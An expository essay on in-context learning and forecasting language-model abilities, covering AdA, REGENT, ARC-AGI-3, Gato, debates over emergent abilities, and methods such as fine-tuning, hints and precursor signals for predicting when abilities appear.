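With its weights fixed, AdA scored higher with more trials on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 test tasks from outside the training set. The team also wrote 30 tasks by hand and compared AdA with human players on them. Both improved from trial to trial, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players'. The comparison of absolute scores is less reliable because the players complained of lag.

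AdA depended heavily on the tasks it trained on. It could not solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, although people could, and such situations were extremely rare in its training world. An agent trained on a pool of 200 million tasks also did worse than one trained on a pool of 25 billion.

The team compared transformers with between 6 million and 265 million weights and found that performance rose with size roughly in a straight line on logarithmic scales. The line was steeper when the agent had more trials, so extra size helped adaptation more than it helped first attempts. Someone could have forecast the largest network's performance reasonably well from the smaller networks' results.

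### Finding the right moment in a demonstration

*REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) returned to Gato's kind of tasks and, like Gato, put demonstrations by others in the context, whereas AdA learns from its own attempts. To get around the short context window, it gives the agent only the 19 recorded moments that most resemble the present one, each with the action the expert took, rather than a whole demonstration.

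The researchers arranged the training data in the same form. For every moment in a training episode, a program searched other demonstrations of the same environment for the 19 closest matches and put them in front. The agent, REGENT, then combines two suggestions for what to do:

action = *e*^(−10*d*) × (action from the closest match) + (1 − *e*^(−10*d*)) × (transformer's action)

Here *d* is the distance between the present moment and its closest match, on a scale from 0 to 1. The copied action gets 61 per cent of the weight at a distance of 0.05 and 5 per cent at 0.3.

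REGENT could act in several Atari games and simulated robot tasks that were not in its training data, without fine-tuning. It clearly outperformed JAT, an open reproduction of Gato, even after the researchers fine-tuned JAT on demonstrations of the new tasks. REGENT was also smaller, with 139 million weights compared with JAT's 193 million. It did poorly on very long games and on robots with unfamiliar bodies.

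It is less clear how much of this ability comes from the transformer. Sridhar and colleagues also tested a program with no training at all, which finds the closest recorded moment and copies the expert's action. It matched or beat the leading generalist agents. The program works on game screens roughly as an induction head works on tokens. REGENT consistently improved on it, so the transformer adds something. But when the researchers removed the copied action from the formula, REGENT did no better than random in unseen environments. The transformer had learned to correct a copied action and could not adapt to a new environment without one.

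For comparison, the researchers gave JAT retrieved moments at test time only. Its results improved but stayed far below REGENT's. The researchers credit both REGENT's architecture and its training with retrieved examples, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

Sridhar and colleagues distinguish their agent, REGENT, from earlier agents by the kinds of change it can adapt to. Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer adapt to new goals within a familiar environment, such as a new target location in the same room. REGENT adapts to new screens, controls and rules, at least within the families of games and robot tasks it trained on. According to Sridhar and colleagues, several widely used robot models of the time, such as Octo and OpenVLA, had not demonstrated any in-context learning.

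### Games without instructions

Large language models now also act in environments that nobody has explained to them. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems on puzzles, built a set of games for this purpose and described them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a square. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or what counts as winning.

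Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to win by luck and lets the player learn how the game works, while later levels combine what the player should have learned. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge of language helps little. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined.

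The score measures how few moves a system needs compared with first-time human players, not just the share of games it finishes. Reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score, but trying every key at random does, because each try counts as a move. A model with fixed weights can do well only by using what its earlier moves revealed. This is in-context learning in the broad sense, closer to what AdA does than to GPT-3's few-shot prompting.

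People can solve all the games. In March 2026, the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent.

A model that scores highly on such games may have been trained to learn new games. Language models learn mainly from text, but a developer can also write thousands of similar games and reward a model for solving them, much as DeepMind did for AdA. The model would then have practised learning unfamiliar games, even though the private test games were new to it. Without a public account of what a model practised, outsiders can't tell whether its ability came from such training or was an unplanned product of scale.

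The foundation already suspects something similar about its two earlier tests. Each puzzle in them is a few-shot prompt: a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the system must apply it to a new grid. In March 2026, language models that answer without reasoning first still did badly on the earliest version, while reasoning models had improved greatly. The foundation believes developers had trained the reasoning models, on purpose or not, on large numbers of similar puzzles.

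The evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model receives the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt didn't name the test or say which colour each number stood for. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the test's own colour code. The puzzles must have been in its training data. This shows that the model had been exposed to the format, but it doesn't prove that practice caused the high scores, and it concerns the earlier tests rather than the new games. It is still a good reason not to infer an unplanned ability from a high score on a task that looks unfamiliar.

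### Gato on the four senses

Gato apparently lacked one kind of in-context learning, but it could use a demonstration to work out which of its known tasks to perform. The loss had no term for this ability, so on a strict reading it was not part of the objective. But Reed and colleagues clearly built it into the data by putting demonstrations in front of a quarter of the sequences. They also expected it, since they added the demonstrations to tell similar tasks apart and cited GPT-3 as an inspiration.

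Gato's developers hoped it would learn new tasks from a prompt, but their early tests found no significant sign that it could. They blamed its short context window, and Laskin and colleagues also blamed its expert training data. Gato's size may be a third reason, since the GPT-3 model of about the same size gained little from examples when it had to remove stray symbols from words. Because any of these could have contributed, Gato's failure is weak evidence about whether a larger agent with a longer context window would learn from demonstrations without special training.

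The remaining sense, predictability from smaller models, can't be settled for either ability. Reed and colleagues trained networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights, and found that larger ones did better on the training tasks and needed fewer demonstrations when fine-tuned for block stacking. But they didn't report how all three performed with and without a demonstration in the prompt, which is needed to tell whether the use of prompts also grew steadily with size.

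## What this shows about predicting capabilities

People often cite in-context learning as proof that nobody can foresee what the next language model will be able to do. The argument usually has three steps:

1. In-context learning was not in GPT-3's training objective.
2. Nobody can foresee an ability that is not in the objective.
3. Therefore nobody can predict what language models will be able to do.

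Step 1 is true on a strict reading, but step 2 is false. GPT-3's developers had hypothesised that in-context learning would improve with size. General knowledge isn't in the training objective either, yet the seven smaller models' few-shot scores on TriviaQA would have given a fairly good estimate of the largest model's score. Taken literally, step 2 would mean that nobody could foresee any ability of a language model except predicting text. Including an ability in the objective doesn't make it easy to foresee, either. Kirsch's group trained transformers expressly to learn from examples, and for about 35,000 training steps there was little sign that they would.

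Forecasting an ability depends on a regular pattern, such as a curve that has held across many model sizes. Unintended abilities can follow curves as regular as those of intended ones.

Intentions still matter because they influence what people measure. A developer who wants a model to translate will test translation at every model size, but people don't test for abilities they haven't thought of, so unplanned abilities may well surprise them more often. The remedy is to test more widely, which would be pointless if step 2 were true.

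The answer also depends on what one wants to predict:

- whether larger models will have an ability of a certain kind, such as learning from examples;
- how well a model of a given size will do on a given task;
- which tasks the ability will cover.

By 2019, researchers had suggested in print that language models might learn to perform tasks demonstrated in text. Nobody had published a forecast of GPT-3's scores, and no theory indicated that the model would learn to remove stray symbols from words but not to write a word backwards.

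### How a steady improvement can look like a jump

Most research on prediction concerns how well a model will do on a given task. Wei and colleagues collected cases where predicting this seemed hopeless. One was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

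Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. As models grow, their loss falls smoothly, so their chance of getting any one token right rises smoothly too. But a test of long addition usually counts an answer as correct only if every token is correct. If errors on different tokens are independent, then for an answer of *n* tokens

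*p*(whole answer right) ≈ *p*(one token right)^*n*

The table applies this to an answer of ten tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 10.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9 |

From row to row, the chance of getting each token right rises in equal steps, and the number of wrong tokens falls in equal steps. Yet the share of fully correct answers is only about 11 per cent at 0.80 and jumps to about 60 per cent at 0.95. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because on a test of 100 questions the model in the first row would score zero about nine times in ten.

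Errors in real models are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula worked fairly well for GPT-3's arithmetic. They asked four models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion weights, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When answers had four or five digits, the share of fully correct answers seemed to jump as model size increased. When the researchers instead counted the tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest model gave fully correct answers more often than chance.

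The hypothesis also fits the pattern of reported cases. BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tests, many of them scored in several ways. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on it appeared under only two scores, one for matching the whole answer exactly and one for ranking the right answer first among the listed options. With so many combinations of test, score and model family, performance would also appear to jump in some of them by chance.

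Schaeffer and colleagues even created a jump on purpose. They trained transformers of various sizes to label handwritten characters, in a set-up inspired by Chan's, and accuracy rose smoothly with size. When they gave credit only for labelling several images in a row correctly, the same networks appeared to have an emergent ability.

### Jumps that a different score does not remove

These results do not show that every jump is an artefact, and Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may have emergent abilities. Finding a smooth curve after the event also does not show that anyone would have chosen the right score beforehand, so the results do not justify the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable" in an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The strict score is also often the one that matters, since a single wrong digit makes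 an invoice wrong.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps in performance that still appeared when the scoring method changed. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mix of English and Chinese text, and plotted test results against the loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 tests, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school maths problems in both languages), performance stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to rise.

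For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, which can register gradual improvement, and they still found a threshold. A second continuous measure, the Brier score, began to improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to the listed answers, so lower is better. But it can improve without any gain in knowledge. With four options, a model that is certain of a wrong answer scores 2, while one that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75. This weakens one part of the case for a mirage, because Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to make jumps disappear in Google's LaMDA models.

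Berti and colleagues object to another part, a formula for detecting jumps that divides the total change in performance by the size of a typical step. If four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the total change is 85 points and the typical step is 10 points. The result, 8.5, is below the threshold for emergence, although the last step is plainly a jump.

Chance in training can also produce something like a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks trained on addition from different random starting points. The results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around an average, even when measured with a continuous score (the loss on the worst token in each answer). If large models behave the same way, a developer planning a single training run can at best forecast the probability of success.

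So the choice of score explains many reported jumps but not all of them. Abruptness is also only part of what makes abilities hard to predict. An ability that appears suddenly is easy to predict if it always appears at a known loss, and gradual improvement can still be erratic.

### Why single tests are hard to forecast

Scores on multiple-choice tests can change erratically as models grow because they depend on whether the right answer is more probable than every wrong one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10 per cent and the most tempting wrong answer 5 per cent, while a larger model gives them 20 and 25 per cent. The right answer has become twice as probable, but the larger model chooses the wrong one. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well.

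In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the right answer rose with training computation, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. When they expressed the right answer's probability as a share of the total for all the listed answers, only about 40 per cent of the questions had a correlation that high. Switching to the Brier score did not help. A continuous score can therefore smooth out a jump without making a test predictable, which qualifies the lesson of Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 paper.

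Average scores over many tests are easier to predict than scores on individual tests. Suppose 50 abilities each jump from nothing to full strength at a different model size. Each jump raises the average by only 2 percentage points, so the average climbs almost smoothly. The 2024 study cites evidence that, in real models, results pooled over dozens of tests gave clearer trends than individual results. A developer can therefore forecast an average score quite well and still be wrong about a particular test.

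*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also contrasts loss, which can follow a smooth curve, with individual tasks, some of which improve while others level off or get worse. No single formula fits every task, so the paper trains a network to predict a model's accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard S-shaped curve. But the method relies on earlier scores, which are little help for prediction when they are all at chance.

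Some failures of prediction may come from badly trained small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted curves to the loss of models with 4 to 34 million weights and checked them on a model with 268 million. They got an accurate curve when they tried 256 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, but could see no curve when they tried only four. Small models are more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million weights, 7.9 per cent of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

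A trend may therefore look irregular, and so "not predictable from smaller models", only because nobody tuned the smaller models carefully. However, the experiments by Lourie and colleagues concern the loss. For abilities, they cite earlier work in which as few as 39 per cent of tasks followed a reliable curve.

They also rely on a finding close to Du's, that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss. This lets a developer use a cheap model to learn about an expensive one if both reach the same loss. It is less useful at the frontier, where a developer may be able to forecast that the next model will reach a loss of, say, 1.5, but has no existing model with that loss to examine.

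### Getting a signal from models that fail

When every existing model scores at chance, researchers can look for signs of an ability in some other way. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned weak models on a task and found that they began to beat chance at a stage when few-shot prompting still failed. The more examples they used for fine-tuning, the weaker the models that could succeed. They described performance as flat until the loss falls to a threshold *E*, and rising in a straight line after that:

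score = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*

The threshold depends on *D*, the number of fine-tuning examples:

*E*(*D*) = *k* (log *D*)^*α* + *C*

The method estimates the constants from fine-tuned models, then sets *D* to the number of examples in a few-shot prompt. This gives the loss at which few-shot prompting should begin to work. In effect, the method uses in-weights learning in weak models to forecast in-context learning in stronger ones.

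The forecasts used checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights and were checked against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. An error of that size can still correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate forecast for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, about 0.15 nats separated the model with 70 billion weights from a hypothetical one with about 325 billion.

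The method worked furthest ahead on MMLU, where the first model to beat chance used 4.3 times as much computation as the models behind the forecast. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and about 2 on the other two tests. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had forecast across a factor of 1,000 in computation, but for abilities that its smaller models already showed. The LLaMA 2 forecast concerned difficult programming problems, and nobody can check it without training a larger model on the same data.

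Another approach is to make the test easier. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence each token of the answer. In one series of models, scores on GSM8K stayed near zero until training used about 10²² operations. When the prompt showed half the words of the solution, even a model trained with 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7 per cent.

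In its simplest form, their formula is

accuracy = *σ*(*β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃)

Here *C* is the logarithm of the training computation, *H* is the amount of help, and *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In this formula, extra help and extra computation have the same kind of effect, so results from small models with a lot of help can be used to predict how well large models will perform without help. To forecast a large model's performance, one enters its training computation and sets *H* to zero.

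Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to estimate the score of a model trained with a thousand times as many. The larger model had scored 25.9 per cent, and their estimate was within 3 percentage points of that. A standard curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without.

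These results are strong evidence that a score of zero can hide a regular trend. But they are reconstructions, because the large models already existed and the researchers could compare several kinds of hint. A forecast published before the model was trained would be a harder test. Both methods also require people to choose the task in advance and have examples or worked solutions for it.

### Could in-context learning explain the other abilities?

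If one ability lay behind many others, there would be fewer abilities to predict separately. Lu and others proposed in 2024 that in-context learning accounts for most of the claimed emergent abilities. Krakauer and colleagues summarise an argument of this kind, in which larger models get predictably better at using the examples in a prompt, and instruction tuning then makes them better at following instructions. On this view, the same improvement underlies addition, unscrambling words and answering exam questions, even though these abilities may seem to appear separately.

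This is plausible for the cases that Wei and colleagues measured with few-shot prompts, since a model that can't use the examples may fail even if it has the other abilities the task requires. It would also make the list of emergent abilities easier to explain. A developer could track one general skill instead of waiting for more than a hundred abilities to appear unexpectedly.

Forecasting how well a model learns in context would not be enough to predict which tasks it can do. The same GPT-3 model could remove stray symbols from words but could not reverse words, so the difference must come from what else it had learned, such as spelling, and from what each task demands. For general-knowledge questions, a forecaster would also need to know how many facts the model had stored. Even when a new ability is attributed to in-context learning, predicting it therefore depends partly on what the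 model's weights already encode.

### A forecast made during training

All the methods so far compare one model with another. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), Gunner Levi Howe, who gives no institutional affiliation, tried to predict when an ability would appear within a single training run. He chose induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, because an induction head depends on a previous-token head, whose appearance might serve as a warning.

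Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The networks acquired induction in almost the same order as they formed the previous-token head, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The head's formation gave a median warning of 975 steps, roughly 15 per cent of the time induction took to appear.

The training loss ranked the networks equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps. By then induction was already forming, so the loss was of little use as a forecast. A high correlation alone would not have shown this difference in warning time.

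Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new networks. It predicted that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the warning. The prediction was right for all ten networks of a wider design and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language. He also trained networks that could not acquire induction, because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The rule gave no warning for any of them.

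A further experiment exposed a weakness. In some languages, knowing the previous token is useful for predicting the next one even if nothing repeats. Howe built such a language, prevented the networks from acquiring induction, and got a false alarm in all ten cases. The false alarms stopped when he also required a small improvement in the networks' ability to copy. Changing the learning rate altered the length of the warning as well, so he replaced the fixed number of steps with a ratio:

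time of induction ≈ 1.19 × time of warning

This rule was right for five new networks out of five, although he has no explanation for the number.

The experiment is good evidence that an ability can appear abruptly and still be preceded by a warning sign. The test was fairly narrow, because the slowest network took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest to acquire induction, so guessing the average for every network would have been fairly accurate. The previous-token head also appeared before induction in public checkpoints of larger models, but those models can't show whether the method predicts differences between runs. Howe does not claim that the method would work for the largest models. It requires a known precursor, and most abilities that worry developers have no known precursor. Developers of large models also train too few of them to measure how often the warning is false.

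In practice, the method predicts when an ability will appear, but only for abilities that researchers already understand. They had to discover induction heads in finished models before they could watch for them in new ones.

### Abilities found in finished models

Even a finished model can have abilities that nobody knows about. The best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, often by including worked examples. The prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model must already have been able to benefit from it.

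Wei and colleagues report that writing out the steps on maths word problems beat ordinary few-shot prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Someone who tried the technique on a small model would have concluded that it was useless. Wei's group also list a version without worked examples as an ability of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 model, citing research from 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had trained some later versions of GPT-3 further, so it is hard to say how much of that ability the original model had.

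The model size at which an ability seems to appear can also depend on how people test for it. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 needed 175 billion weights to add four- or five-digit numbers. In another experiment on Wei's list, researchers fine-tuned models to write out their intermediate results, which helped with eight-digit addition at only 40 million weights. The two experiments used different models and training, but the sizes differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so it is hard to name a single scale at which language models learn to add.

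A model's developers can also be wrong about why it fails. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 could not judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences because it read only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM, which also reads left to right, later beat chance on this task with 540 billion weights, though not with 62 billion.

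*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) adds that post-training can substantially change a model's performance without any change in pre-training computation. A curve fitted to pre-training computation therefore misses part of what determines the abilities of a released chatbot. Wei and colleagues think nobody knows the full range of tasks that language models can do with few-shot prompts.

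### Before training and before release

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with ten times as much computation as its last one. If it keeps the same data and design and has tuned its small models well, it can forecast the new model's loss with some confidence. It can also extrapolate scores on tests where its current models beat chance, though it should trust the average across tests more than any single result. For important tests that its models still fail completely, it can fine-tune them or give them hints to look for a trend.

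These forecasts become less reliable if the developer changes the data or the architecture, because models with equal loss may then differ in ability. Different post-training can also change the scores. The developer can't extend a curve for a task that nobody has thought to test. It might reasonably expect the new model to be better at learning from examples, but it can't list what users will teach the model.

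Once the model exists, the developer can test it directly. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because a different prompt might have worked. If the ability could be dangerous, testers should try prompts with worked examples and written-out steps. They should also fine-tune the model on the task, since Snell's experiments show that fine-tuning can bring out an ability before prompting does. If the model still fails, the developer has better reason to think that users will not find the ability soon.

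The number of attempts matters too. A model that fails 300 times in a row could still have a success rate of 1 per cent, and a user who made 1,000 attempts would expect about ten successes. That rate would make the model useless for arithmetic, but it could matter for finding a flaw in a bank's software, where an attacker may need only one success.

Users will also keep inventing prompts after release, as they did with GPT-3. A company that hosts its model can respond to an unwelcome discovery by retraining the model or withdrawing it, but if it has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies.
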